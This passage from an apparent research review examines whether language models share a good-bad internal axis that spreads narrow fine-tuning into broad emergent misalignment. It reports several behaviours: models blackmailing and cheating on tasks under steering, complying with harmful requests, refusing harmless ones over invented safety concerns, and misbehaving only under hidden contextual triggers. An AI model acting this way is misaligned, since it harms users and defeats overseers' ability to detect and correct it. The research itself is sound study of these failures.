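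The six moral directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26. Six non-moral probes built in the same way, including ones for sentiment, grammaticality and tense, averaged 0.013. The moral concerns therefore share something that these other properties don't. If each moral direction has a common part and a part of its own, a cosine of 0.26 means the common part makes up 26% of its squared length. That is close to the 30% assumed in the toy model of fine-tuning, which was enough to produce considerable spread.

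The common part may not distinguish good from bad, though. The probes compared moral sentences with neutral ones, so the common part could represent only whether a sentence is about morality. Sentences about rescuing a child and abandoning one would then fall on the same side. It could also represent emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson identifies a control that would settle whether it represents emotional charge, but did not run it.

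The overlap appeared early in training. The average cosine was 0.06 at the start, rose to 0.34 after 5,000 steps and then declined to 0.29 by step 36,000. The model apparently first learned something the moral concerns have in common and then gradually learned to distinguish them. A version with 7 billion parameters and a model with a different architecture had similar geometry.

There is less agreement about which concerns belong together. Moral foundations theory puts care, fairness and liberty in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another. Neither Reblitz-Richardson nor *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found this division. In Reblitz-Richardson's model, care most often grouped with sanctity. In the other study's 14 models, care and sanctity each stood apart, while fairness, loyalty and authority lay close together. Fairness was nearer to authority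 than to care in 12 of the 14. The studies measured distance differently, so the exact groupings may depend on the method. Both found that moral concerns are related but not interchangeable.

### How far the kinds of good overlap

Different kinds of good seem to overlap partly, to an extent that depends on the model. Where researchers compared the directions themselves, the cosines or near-cosines mostly fell between 0.25 and 0.7. With that much overlap, a narrow lesson could spread, but a model could also become worse in one respect without becoming equally bad in others. The evidence for a shared direction is weakest for price, because its relationship with morality changed sign between layers. In Llama-3.3-70B, truth overlaps with ethical conduct but not with every kind of honesty.

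Mixed ratings are most common in small or older models, and several of the most capable models tested rate morality, grammar and price separately. This fits poorly with the idea that such mixing causes emergent misalignment, which was strong in GPT-4.1 and nearly absent in weaker models. The idea could still be right, because a model could give separate ratings when asked and still have directions that overlap enough for training to move both. *Value Entanglement* proposes that the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread because the model's representations of different kinds of value are already close together, but it leaves testing this to future work. Testing it would require measuring the overlap in several models, fine-tuning each on the same narrow data and checking whether the models with more overlap became more broadly misaligned.

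## Steering experiments on sentiment, preference and confidence

Researchers have steered the sentiment of models' text since 2017. More recently, they have steered which tasks a model chooses and how confident it is in its own work.

### From a sentiment neuron to sentiment directions

In 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although the network was trained without sentiment labels. The network wrote praise when they fixed that unit at one extreme and complaints when they fixed it at the other. Learning to predict text can therefore produce a good-bad scale that a network uses when it writes. But the experiment can't show whether the same unit would separate kindness from cruelty, because the network was trained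 only on product reviews.

In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2 XL by subtracting its activations for "Hate" from its activations for "Love" and adding the resulting direction while the model continued the prompt "I hate you because". The continuations became affectionate. This method, called *activation addition*, needs no training, but it is hard to tell from two words what else the direction affects.

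Andy Zou and colleagues extended the approach later that year under the name *representation engineering*. They contrasted prompts to find separate directions for honesty, morality, various emotions and other concepts, and then used those directions to steer models. In one result that crossed domains, making a chat model happier also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. Because each concept had its own direction, the work did not show how much the directions had in common.

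Also in 2023, Curt Tigges and colleagues tested whether models depend on a sentiment direction. Several methods of finding one in GPT-2 and similar models produced nearly the same direction. Removing it eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy in classifying film reviews as positive or negative. This is good evidence that models use a sentiment direction to judge sentiment, but the researchers didn't test code, truth or conduct.

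### A direction for what a model chooses

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, started from choices instead of words. They showed Google's Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time and had it choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included everyday requests, competition maths and requests for help with something harmful. From the choices they estimated a *utility* for each task. The standard method assumes that a task's appeal varies around an average μ with standard deviation σ, which gives

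P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ is 1 for task A and 0 for task B, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose A with probability Φ(1), or 84% of the time.

They then fitted a linear probe to predict each task's utility from Gemma's activation at the token that ends the user's message. The probe's weights are the *preference vector*. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.867 with the utilities of tasks held back from training. When they left one of 14 topics out of the training data and tested the probe on that topic, the correlation was still 0.834. The correlations for the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B were 0.943 and 0.872. A similar probe on a text encoder, a model that represents the content of a text but doesn't choose between tasks, did worse, especially on topics left out of training. The preference vector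 therefore captures more than which topics the model likes.

It also responds to small changes in the prompt. Telling a model "you adore cheese" raised the scores of tasks about cheese, and across many such instructions the changes in score correlated with the changes in choices at about 0.95. In another test, Gilg and colleagues changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to give the character a new interest or dislike. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the task that matched the sentence changed the most out of 50 tasks.

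Some evidence suggests that the vector spans unrelated domains. Although the probe was trained only on choices between tasks, it scored true statements higher than false ones, with averages 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma. But the text encoder was competitive on this test, so a description of the statements might be enough to explain the result.

To steer Gemma, Gilg and colleagues added the vector to the activations for one task in the prompt and subtracted it from those for the other. At layer 23, this moved the chance that Gemma chose a given task from about 1% to about 99%. The largest vector they added was only 6% of the average length of an activation, and a random vector of the same length had no effect. Steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless. They chose the range of strengths after seeing the results, but that choice can't explain much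 of such a large change.

### What the active character favours

Gilg and colleagues next prompted Gemma to play Damien Kross, a villain who enjoys suffering and is disgusted by constructive work. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and added a compliant response to each. With the ordinary assistant, the harmful exchanges scored an average of 4.52 lower on the probe than the harmless ones. With the villain, they scored 1.15 higher, although the probe was trained only on the assistant's choices.

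The text encoder's scores for the same conversations didn't flip. The difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01, so the harmful exchanges still scored lower. Playing a character isn't enough to cause the flip, because a prompt for Aura, a character who claims to have inner experiences, only reduced the difference.

The preference vector therefore tracks what the active character favours rather than what is morally good. If the shared axis measures preference, a model could become misaligned without its activations moving towards the "bad" end. It could keep the same axis and start to rate cruelty highly, as the villain does. Researchers who checked only for a shift towards "bad" would miss this change.

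The results of steering the model's open-ended answers fit this reading. Pushing the villain towards the preferred end raised a judge's rating of its evilness from 3.14 to 4.9. The ordinary assistant's rating stayed at 1.02, the bottom of the scale, at every steering strength and in both directions.

The assistant did change in other ways. A strong push towards the preferred end raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and it rated its willingness to do a task at 12 out of 10. An equally strong push the other way made it refuse harmless requests over invented safety concerns. Neither effect looks much like emergent misalignment, because the assistant didn't start giving malicious answers to innocent questions.

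Steering could make the villain choose a harmless task, which goes against its character prompt. This suggests that the vector doesn't just make Gemma follow its prompt more closely. Gilg and colleagues also gave the assistant no character prompt, either when training the probe or when steering.

### Limits of the preference vector

The clean flip occurred only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the score at the end of the response. The villain prompt shrank the difference without reversing it at the end of the user's message in Gemma and at both points in Qwen-3.5-122B. The vector predicted the villain's choices only modestly, with a correlation of 0.243. The assistant's utilities would have been a worse predictor, since they correlated with the villain's at −0.146.

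Steering failed in Qwen-3.5-122B. It changed the model's choices by about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, although the probe predicted utilities even better in Qwen. The Qwen test was a small pilot with only ten pairs of tasks.

Even in Gemma, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same when Gilg and colleagues removed the vector from the activations. Oddly, removing a random direction changed more choices. Most likely, the information is spread over many directions in Gemma, so pushing along one of them can control a choice even though removing it does little.

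The evidence from fine-tuning is the most relevant to emergent misalignment, and it is mixed. Other researchers had fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B into eleven characters, one of which hides malice in helpful-looking advice. A probe trained on the original model predicted every character's choices better than the original model's own utilities did. But Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist, partly on the kind of medical and financial answers that cause emergent misalignment. The assistant's probe largely failed to predict the sadist's utilities (−0.10), and the sadist's probe largely failed to predict the assistant's (0.05). Fine-tuning may therefore sometimes create a new preference direction instead of reusing the old one. The sadist result comes from a single model, but it is the closest of these tests to emergent misalignment, and it counts against a shared preference direction.

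### A direction for being on the right track

In reinforcement learning, the *value* of a situation is the total reward an agent can expect from that point on. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that represents a similar quantity, the likelihood that the model's current approach will succeed.

Jiang and colleagues used 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash". The player learns only whether each attempt succeeded (+1) or failed (−1). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's turns so that the player discovered the rule at a chosen moment. In one example, the player already knows the rule and turns "I just ate a sandwich" into "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it". The attempt succeeds at the dash. For each conversation, they subtracted the average activation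 before the point of success from the average activation after it, then averaged the differences over all the conversations to get the *value axis*. For 25 new rules, the axis distinguished words before the point of success from words after it with an AUC above 0.95.

The words after the point of success always come later in the paragraph, so the axis might partly represent position in the text. Its behaviour on other kinds of text makes this less worrying.

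Jiang and colleagues had the model solve 455 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and then asked whether its answer was correct. Projections onto the axis were higher for "yes" than for "no". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, projections were higher for "no". The axis therefore doesn't just represent agreement, though Lu and colleagues' valence–assent axis still might.

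The projection also fell sharply just before the model *backtracked*, that is, wrote something like "Wait" and reconsidered. Steering towards low value made the model backtrack more often and lowered its stated confidence, and steering towards high value did the opposite. On programming problems, steering towards high value produced shorter solutions with fewer comments.

Correct programs tended to score higher on the axis than corrupted ones. The difference was largest when the researchers shuffled the lines (1.05 standard deviations) and smaller when the program had a realistic bug. Replacing the variable names with single letters lowered the score by 0.69 standard deviations, even though the program still works. The axis seems to respond partly to how tidy the code looks. Jiang and colleagues didn't test insecure code, and its score is hard to predict because it can look tidy and do what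 the user asked.

Among real users' questions, ones such as whether Taiwan is part of China scored lowest, and requests to extract a figure from a document scored highest. A version of the model without assistant training didn't show this pattern. The pattern makes sense if the axis measures expected success, since asking a political question isn't morally bad.

### Training a model to prefer a word

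Jiang and colleagues also tested whether training changes what scores highly on the axis. They trained 50 copies of the model, each to pick one particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over the other in each pair it is shown. On average, the copies chose their word 27% of the time before training and 88% after.

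The training made no reference to the value axis, but afterwards the preferred word scored highest of the options in 36.2% of tests, up from 21%, which was about chance. The effect also extended to coding. When the researchers told a model to use its preferred word in function and variable names, it wrote code with fewer comments, as it did when they steered it towards high value. Models that had learned to avoid a word wrote more comments when they had to use it.

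This is a small case of a narrow lesson affecting unrelated work, and the value axis could plausibly have carried the effect. But Jiang and colleagues didn't block the axis to check whether the change in coding went through it. The effect is also much weaker than emergent misalignment, because it depended on the word being present.

Another of their experiments found no spread. Fine-tuning on school maths problems raised the value of correct answers to new problems of the same kind, but not to problems from a harder maths benchmark. Fine-tuning on science questions had a similarly narrow effect.

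The value axis is also not a preference vector, since the model didn't choose an option more often when Jiang and colleagues raised its value within the user's message. It chose the option about 38% of the time without steering, and less often after a strong push in either direction. A second direction, which they called the *boundary axis*, worked better. They built it by comparing the paragraph in which the player first satisfied the rule with the one the player wrote next, after getting positive feedback. Steering an option along this axis raised its selection rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. The effect is small, but it suggests that Qwen3-8B represents how well its own work is going separately from how good an option is.

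### One axis with two ends, or two axes?

Psychologists dispute whether good and bad feelings are two ends of one axis, and the same question arises for language models. *Negative Before Positive* tested it with 100 sets of prompts, each with a good, a bad and a neutral version. In one set, for example, someone is accepted to a PhD programme, rejected from it, or just receives an email about it. The experiment copied activations from the good or bad version into a run on the neutral version, one layer at a time, and recorded which layer most affected the tone of the next word. In three small models, the effect of good news peaked 53% to 66% of the way through the layers, and the effect of bad news peaked at 14% to 27%. The size of the peak also predicted how negative the response to bad news was, but it predicted little for good news, which suggests that positive valence is spread over more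 layers.

The article concludes from the difference in timing that good and bad are separate processes and not two ends of one axis. This doesn't follow, because a model could detect bad news earlier than good news and still record both along the same direction. The article itself suggests that the timing differs because words such as "rejected" are negative on their own, while good news may take more context to recognise.

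The steering results look more like an axis with good at one end and bad at the other. Adding the good-news direction made 92% to 100% of neutral prompts more positive, depending on the model, and subtracting it made 70% to 84% of them more negative. The bad-news direction, which came from the early layers, had the opposite of the expected effect in the Llama model and little effect in the two Qwen models. The early signal may just detect bad words.

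It is also unclear from the article whether the peak is the largest change in either direction or the largest *increase* in positive tone. If it is the largest increase, the early peak for bad news would be an artefact. Bad news should reduce positive tone, so the largest increase would occur at the layer where copying the activations had the least effect.

Stronger evidence for a two-ended axis comes from Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*. They trained language models to navigate a maze of emoji with no good or bad associations, rewarding them for reaching one emoji and punishing them for reaching another. They found one direction for rewarded moves and another for punished moves, each by subtracting the average activation for all other moves.

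The two directions were nearly opposite. The subtraction accounts for some of this, but it would give a cosine of only about −0.5 if rewarded, punished and neutral moves all differed equally from one another. Steering towards punishment made the models more negative and less confident, and they refused and backtracked more. Steering towards reward had the opposite effects. These effects appeared even in models that had never seen the maze, so the training apparently used an existing axis. The steering results alone don't show that maze training changed how the models behaved on other tasks.

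### Do tone, preference and expected success overlap?

These directions measure different things. Suppose a model playing a villain is writing an effective threatening letter. The tone is hostile, but the villain likes the task and the work is going well, so the model should score low for tone and high for preference and expected success. The letter would presumably also score low on a moral direction. An ordinary assistant happily writing a good thank-you letter should score high on all four. In everyday text, the directions could look like a single axis just because good things tend to occur together.

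No published study appears to have measured the overlap between tone, preference and expected success in one model. The closest comparisons involve emotions. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) compared two directions in each of two small Qwen2.5 models. One ran from negative to positive film reviews or tweets, and the other from sadness, anger, fear and disgust to joy, love, excitement and gratitude. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.04 to 0.23.

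However, a single component accounted for more than 99% of the variation in neutral text. When Khan and colleagues removed it from the emotion directions, the cosine rose to between 0.55 and 0.72. Steering along the cleaned direction also changed the models' sentiment judgments more than steering along any of 50 random directions, which wasn't true of the original direction. Wolfe and Caliskan had found the same problem in GPT-2, where a few very large components hid valence. Low cosines between raw directions may therefore understate how much the directions share.

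The reward–punishment axis from the maze overlaps less with emotion. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) notes that its cosine with the main good–bad component of a set of emotion directions was 0.12, which is above chance but too small for steering along one to have much effect along the other. Williams also argues that studies of this kind haven't established whether their directions represent something like pleasure, a preference or a judgment about value.

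Williams describes another experiment whose results a single axis of good and bad feeling can't easily explain. Anthropic researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with directions for individual emotions. "Desperate" made the model more likely to blackmail and to cheat on tasks, while "loving" made it more sycophantic. "Happy" and "sad" both made blackmail less likely. However, the researchers never steered along the main good–bad component.

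## Which kinds of training data cause broad behaviour shifts

Researchers can study how training spreads bad behaviour by varying the training data and seeing which versions make a model worse in general. If a shared good–bad axis causes emergent misalignment, training on any data the model represents as bad should have a broad effect, even if the data is harmless.

### Insecure code and its controls

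Betley's team compared insecure code with two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested again in *Conditional misalignment*. In the first dataset, users made the same requests but received secure code. In the second, users received the same insecure code but had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Neither control dataset made models misaligned on the usual questions.

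Insecure code alone is therefore not enough to cause a broad shift. Betley's team suggested that intent makes the difference, since an assistant that supplies a security hole on request may be helping, while hiding one in ordinary code is hard to explain without malice. A good-versus-bad axis based only on the code can't explain the result, but one based on the whole exchange could, because giving teachers the insecure examples they ask for is good.

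Betley's team also trained models to continue lists of numbers with ones that have bad associations, such as 666 and the neo-Nazi code 1488. *Emergent Misalignment*, a set of conference slides by Betley, Tan and colleagues, reports that only insecure code and these numbers caused the effect among the datasets they tried. A list of numbers can't harm the user, so bad associations may be enough. But the numbers came from a model told to be evil, and they may have carried subtler traces of that instruction. The models trained on these numbers also misbehaved only when a question resembled the training data.

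The slides also report a comparison in which the team fine-tuned a base model, meaning one without assistant training, on insecure code in two formats. The probability of a misaligned answer was 58.2% when the format labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant, and 5.6% when it labelled them as two users. The code was equally insecure in both formats, so its badness can't explain the difference, and who seemed to be writing it mattered a great deal.

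Dubiński and colleagues found that training on insecure code can still cause broad misalignment when there is a good reason for the code. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had asked for, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions. But when they surrounded those questions with text about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was only 0.3% for GPT-4o and near zero for models trained on secure code.

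They deliberately produced a similar pattern by training on recipes. In the training data, every fish recipe contained poison and every other recipe was safe. GPT-4o, trained on a mixture with 20% poisoned recipes, gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A shared axis can explain why training on poisoned recipes affects answers unrelated to recipes, but not why this happens only when the sea or fish come up, so the model must also have learned when to behave badly.

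### Wrong advice and unpopular chemistry answers

Training on wrong advice causes broad misalignment across many subjects. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. It then wrote a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Training on the wrong answers caused similar amounts of misalignment in every subject, and more than training on insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. This makes more sense if convincing errors are further towards the bad end of the good-versus-bad axis because they are more likely to fool someone. If the axis measured how inaccurate an answer is, obvious errors should have had the larger effect.

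Training on good answers to the same prompts usually changes a model's behaviour little. Domingues and colleagues ran this control for twelve of their thirteen datasets and found hardly any change. They also found that the usual eight questions miss some of the spread. Models trained on insecure code or wrong maths scored 0.00 on those questions, averaged over eight models. Yet insecure code raised discrimination by 18% of the maximum possible increase, and wrong maths raised deception by 31% of the maximum.

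Zhang and colleagues trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more. A shared good–bad direction would explain that difference, but not why popular, presumably correct answers caused any misalignment. Some of the misalignment may come from training a model to answer differently from how it usually does.

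### Unpopular tastes

Woodruff observed that models already misaligned by training on medical disinformation, lies or cheating all tended to express preferences for art, music and atmospheres that most people dislike. Woodruff then tested the reverse by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on conversations in which a user asks an open-ended question about taste and the assistant expresses an unpopular preference. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the evaluations from the original study.

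In a control dataset, the assistant expressed popular preferences in the same contexts and just as strongly. Training on it caused notably less misalignment. Unpopular preferences still had a broad effect when the assistant expressed them mildly and explained them at length. Woodruff found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-32B. So having opinions, or stating them forcefully, can't be the whole cause of the misalignment.

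Woodruff chose some unpopular tastes that misaligned models had expressed and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to generate more, so the tastes weren't a random sample of unpopular ones. The experiment shows that tastes typical of misaligned models can make another model misaligned, but it is weaker evidence that any unpopular taste would.

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and found a smaller effect, with 5.88% of coherent answers misaligned. They treat this rate as a baseline for harmless but unusual training data, which researchers should take into account in other experiments before claiming a special mechanism. When they rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, so the gap between 15.9% and 5.88% may come partly from the scoring.

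### One "ought", an edgy character or unpopularity itself?

Commenters on Woodruff's post proposed three explanations. One commenter argued that beliefs, morals and tastes all involve an "ought": people ought to believe in general relativity, ought not to cause pointless suffering and ought to think ham and pineapple is the best pizza topping. In the commenter's view, training optimises a single target that doesn't cleanly separate what is true, right and tasteful, so changing a model's tastes also disturbs its morals.

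This is a philosophical version of the shared-axis hypothesis, but a single training target doesn't require a single representation. Models learn arithmetic and grammar from the same target without confusing them, and in *Value Entanglement* several capable models rated morality, grammar and price almost independently. The argument is a reason to look for a shared direction, but only measurements can show that one exists.

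Another commenter suspected that the model learns to play someone edgy. A person who smirks while naming a widely mocked band as a favourite wants a reaction, and might invite Hitler to an imaginary dinner party for the same reason, whereas someone who admits the same taste with embarrassment probably just likes the band. The commenter suggested training on sheepish confessions, on conversations in which the user asks for an unpopular preference, or on text from a setting where the usual tastes are reversed, such as a doom metal forum, where praising Taylor Swift would be provocative. Woodruff's mild, well-explained preferences count somewhat against this explanation, although stating a preference mildly is different from being embarrassed by it.

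The remaining possibility is that the model learns to give unpopular answers, many of which happen to be bad. Few people believe in a flat Earth, and few approve of selling fake designer handbags. To test this, the commenter who suggested it asked Claude Sonnet 4 for ethical but unpopular opinions. One was that "follow your passion" is poor career advice. A model trained on unpopular tastes has probably learned to give unpopular answers if it keeps this opinion, and bad ones if it starts to recommend following your passion. The commenter expected an answer that was both bad and unpopular, such as taking the best-paid job and spending all the money on yourself.

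A stronger version of the test would also vary the training data, using one dataset of popular but bad answers and another of unpopular but good ones. If a good–bad axis causes the spread, only the popular but bad answers should produce broad misalignment. The unpopular but good answers should have the broader effect if unpopularity spreads instead.

The commenter proposed the test but did not run it, and existing experiments address it only indirectly. The closest is probably Domingues and colleagues' dataset of sycophantic answers, which please the user but are bad. Training on it shifted the models' other behaviours by an average of 0.33, more than twice as much as training on wrong financial advice did. This suggests that broad shifts come from the badness of the training data rather than its unpopularity, but the evidence is weak because people who enjoy flattery may still disapprove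 of it.

### Scatology and swearing

Woodruff's result led Jonathan Bostock to ask how harmless training data can be and still cause emergent misalignment. For *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock had Claude write 200 harmless answers that all mention excrement. One, for example, suggests that a farmer use manure to improve crop yields. Bostock fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on these answers and sampled 200 responses to each of the original eight questions. Most were fine, but a few were harmful and had nothing to do with excrement. One stated a wish for instructions on hacking a government database, and another encouraged a user to mix household cleaning products.

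Training on normal answers to the same questions produced less harm. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the scatological training changed the model more. The model initially assigned much lower probability to the scatological answers, so their training loss started at about 6, compared with about 3 for the normal answers, and both fell to about 1.

Gupta and colleagues also repeated this experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, and 4.52% of coherent answers were misaligned. Owain Evans, one of the original team, commented on Bostock's post that even harmless fine-tuning can cause 1% to 2% misalignment on these questions. The scatological effect is probably real but not far above that level.

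One explanation in the comments is that models represent normal and good behaviour in overlapping ways, so training a model towards abnormal behaviour also pushes it towards bad behaviour. Unlike the good–bad axis explanation, this one predicts that training on any strange data should do some harm, even if nobody would call the data bad.

The sequel *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* provides some evidence against this. Its author rewrote the scatological answers in the language of non-dualism, a family of spiritual teachings on which everything is ultimately one. The new data was even stranger to the model, with a starting loss of about 7, but training on it led to fewer harmful answers. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model replied that power is an illusion. A commenter objected that the model had probably learned the spiritual style and ignored the excrement.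 That is a fair objection to the claim that non-dual language cures misalignment, but it doesn't explain why such a large and strange change led to so few harmful answers. The result is easier to explain if the model took on a serene character.

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* changed only the style of the training data. The researcher took factual answers about Wikipedia topics, had a model add swearing without changing the facts, and kept only the examples that both this model and a second one judged acceptable apart from the swearing. The researcher then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the remaining examples, about 2,000 in total.

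The fine-tuned model became rude and sometimes selfish, but rarely malicious. When asked for a wish, it once requested the FBI's file on the rock band The Doors. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often favoured far-left policies such as a global minimum wage, and defended them by their benefits. The researcher reviewed the 75 answers with the worst automatic scores and judged far fewer of them malicious than the scores implied. All of them seemed like answers that a person who swears a lot might give.

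Training on swearing gave the model a different personality from training on insecure code. If swearing were just a milder kind of bad, it should have produced a milder version of the same behaviour, so this result is a problem for the idea of a single good-versus-bad axis. It suggests that the model learned something about the kind of person who swears. The evidence is limited, because one person reviewed most of the answers and the experiment used one small model.

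The automatic judges also marked answers down for profanity when they were supposed to score alignment. One gave a harmless description of the Svalbard seed vault 10 out of 100, apparently because it was full of swearing. The researcher switched judges and added an instruction to ignore profanity, which reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

### Good data

If the axis works in both directions, training a model on good answers in one subject should improve its behaviour in others. Del Pinal and colleagues found a similar effect in a small model, which became safer in general after learning to handle one kind of request well.

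A simpler experiment used two subjects that are further apart. GPT-4o answered about 6,000 bioethics questions, following four standard principles of medical ethics. The experimenters trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model from Meta, on these answers and then asked it 50 questions about environmental policy. GPT-4o rated Llama's answers out of 100, and after the training the average rose from 77.6 to 82.4 for alignment and from 81.8 to 84.9 for coherence.

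The improvement may come more from better answering than from better values. In a published example about fishing quotas, the original model listed advantages and disadvantages without answering the question, while the trained model took a position. Bioethics and environmental policy questions both require a judgment about competing interests, so the tasks were similar despite the different topics. The same model's scores on the original study's questions also rose after it trained on its own answers to everyday requests with no particular ethical content.

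Mixing good data into harmful training data can hide misalignment without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% helpful chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25.0% when they told it to format its answers as Python text. With the same instruction, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. If the two kinds of data just moved the model in opposite directions along one axis, more good data should have reduced misalignment by a similar proportion with and without the instruction. Training on good data afterwards worked much better, and 10,000 examples of helpful chat brought the rate with the Python instruction down to 0.41%.

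### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues pose the most direct challenge to a shared axis. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models' answers were less evil on questions further from the training data. The questions were 822 requests from real users, chosen because a model could plausibly give an evil answer to each. Li and colleagues measured distance as the angle between a request's activation and the average activation for the training prompts. The correlation between distance and evil was close to zero in the original models (−0.07) and −0.73 after fine-tuning, so the pattern came from the training.

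The fall in evil behaviour with distance from the training data may partly reflect how much freedom a request allows. "Write me a poem" leaves more room for evil than "translate this sentence". For the medical, financial and sports datasets, the requests closest to the training data also tended to be the most open-ended. That wasn't the case for insecure code, yet evil behaviour still fell with distance, so openness can't explain the whole pattern.

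A rank correlation also doesn't measure how far the effect falls. Suppose one model's evil scores at five increasing distances from its training data are 60, 50, 45, 42 and 40, and another's are 60, 30, 10, 2 and 0. Both sets of scores have a rank correlation of −1 with distance, but the first model remains fairly evil on every subject, while the second is evil only on subjects near its training data.

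Even a fall to zero would be compatible with a shared direction. The toy model of fine-tuning added the same shift to every activation, but real training changes the model's weights. In the simplest case, a single training step on an example with activation x adds a matrix to one layer's weights:

ΔW = s xᵀ

Here s is the direction in which the step pushes the layer's output. For a new question with activation x′, the output changes by

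ΔW x′ = (x · x′) s

Every question moves along the same direction s, but how far it moves depends on how much its activation overlaps with the training example's. If both activations have length 1, a question with a cosine of 0.9 moves three times as far as one with a cosine of 0.3, and a question whose activation is perpendicular to the training example's doesn't move.

Li and colleagues' result therefore limits how far a shared axis can spread what a model learns, but is compatible with such an axis existing. It does contradict the simplest version of the idea, in which training makes a model equally bad in every domain. To tell whether behaviour spreads through a shared axis or only because the domains resemble each other, researchers have to measure the direction in which activations move as well as how far the behaviour spreads.

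Distance also leaves much of the variation in answers unexplained. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the original eight questions, which hardly changed their meaning. On average, the versions of a question that drew the most and least evil answers differed by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Distance barely predicted these differences, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.06. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that the original model's activations for a question explained only 20% to 50% of the variance in how harmless the answers were after training.

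### Other languages and older moral codes

One sceptic disputes the view that emergent misalignment shows models understand what goodness is. The sceptic has proposed two experiments and strongly predicts that the results will contradict that view. In the first, researchers would train a model on malicious code with Arabic prompts and then talk to it in Arabic. If the model has a single notion of goodness, it should violate the same values as in English. The sceptic expects it to violate the values most common in Arabic text instead.

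The second experiment would use a model trained only on old documents. Researchers would train it further to approve of murder, then ask it about women's rights and empire. If the model had a true sense of goodness, it would turn against women's rights and in favour of empire, because both changes are bad by modern standards. If it had instead learned the opinions of its period, it might do the reverse, since many of its sources presented empire as good.

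Suitable models now exist for the second experiment. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two of them: Ranke-4B, which has versions with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946, and TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens of English written before 1913. *Chronologic* (2026) tested a third, Talkie 1930, which has a base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

If the sceptic is right, a shared axis could still cause emergent misalignment. The axis would run from what is praised in a model's training text to what is condemned there, and the effects of bad training in one subject would spread to others. But Yudkowsky's more hopeful reading would be wrong. Developers could not improve all of a model's values by working on the ones they can see, because the model would improve only by the standards of its training text.

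If nothing spread, the result would be harder to interpret, because the historical models are small and emergent misalignment tends to be weak in less capable models. The historical models' training data also contains nothing about AI assistants, and in Betley and colleagues' base model the effect was about ten times stronger when the format presented the insecure code as an assistant's work.

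## Do differently fine-tuned models shift in the same direction?

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned, but the changes inside the model may differ. If every kind of bad data pushes a model along the same good–bad axis, a direction found in one fine-tuned model should also control the behaviour of another.

### A direction that transfers

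In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, after which it gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time. They computed a *misalignment direction* at each of the model's 48 layers by subtracting the average activation over aligned answers from the average over misaligned ones.

Adding one of these directions to the original chat model at any layer from 12 to 31 made the model misaligned. When the direction was added at the middle layers, up to 50% of the model's answers were misaligned, far more than in the fine-tuned model.

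For the opposite test, they used a lighter version of the medical model, in which training had changed only nine layers and 11.25% of answers were misaligned. Ablating each layer's own direction reduced this to 0%, and ablating the layer 24 direction from every layer reduced it to 1%. They then ablated the medical model's layer 24 direction from a model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, which reduced that model's misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5%.

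Li and colleagues report that the directions Soligo's team found in different models had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. This is strong evidence that the models share something, but their training datasets (about medicine, finance and extreme sports) had more in common than badness. AI models wrote all three in much the same way, and every example is a reply to someone asking for advice. In the toy model of fine-tuning, two datasets that share both a format and the good–bad direction produce average shifts with a cosine of 0.6 / 0.64 = 0.94, even though badness is only half of what they share.

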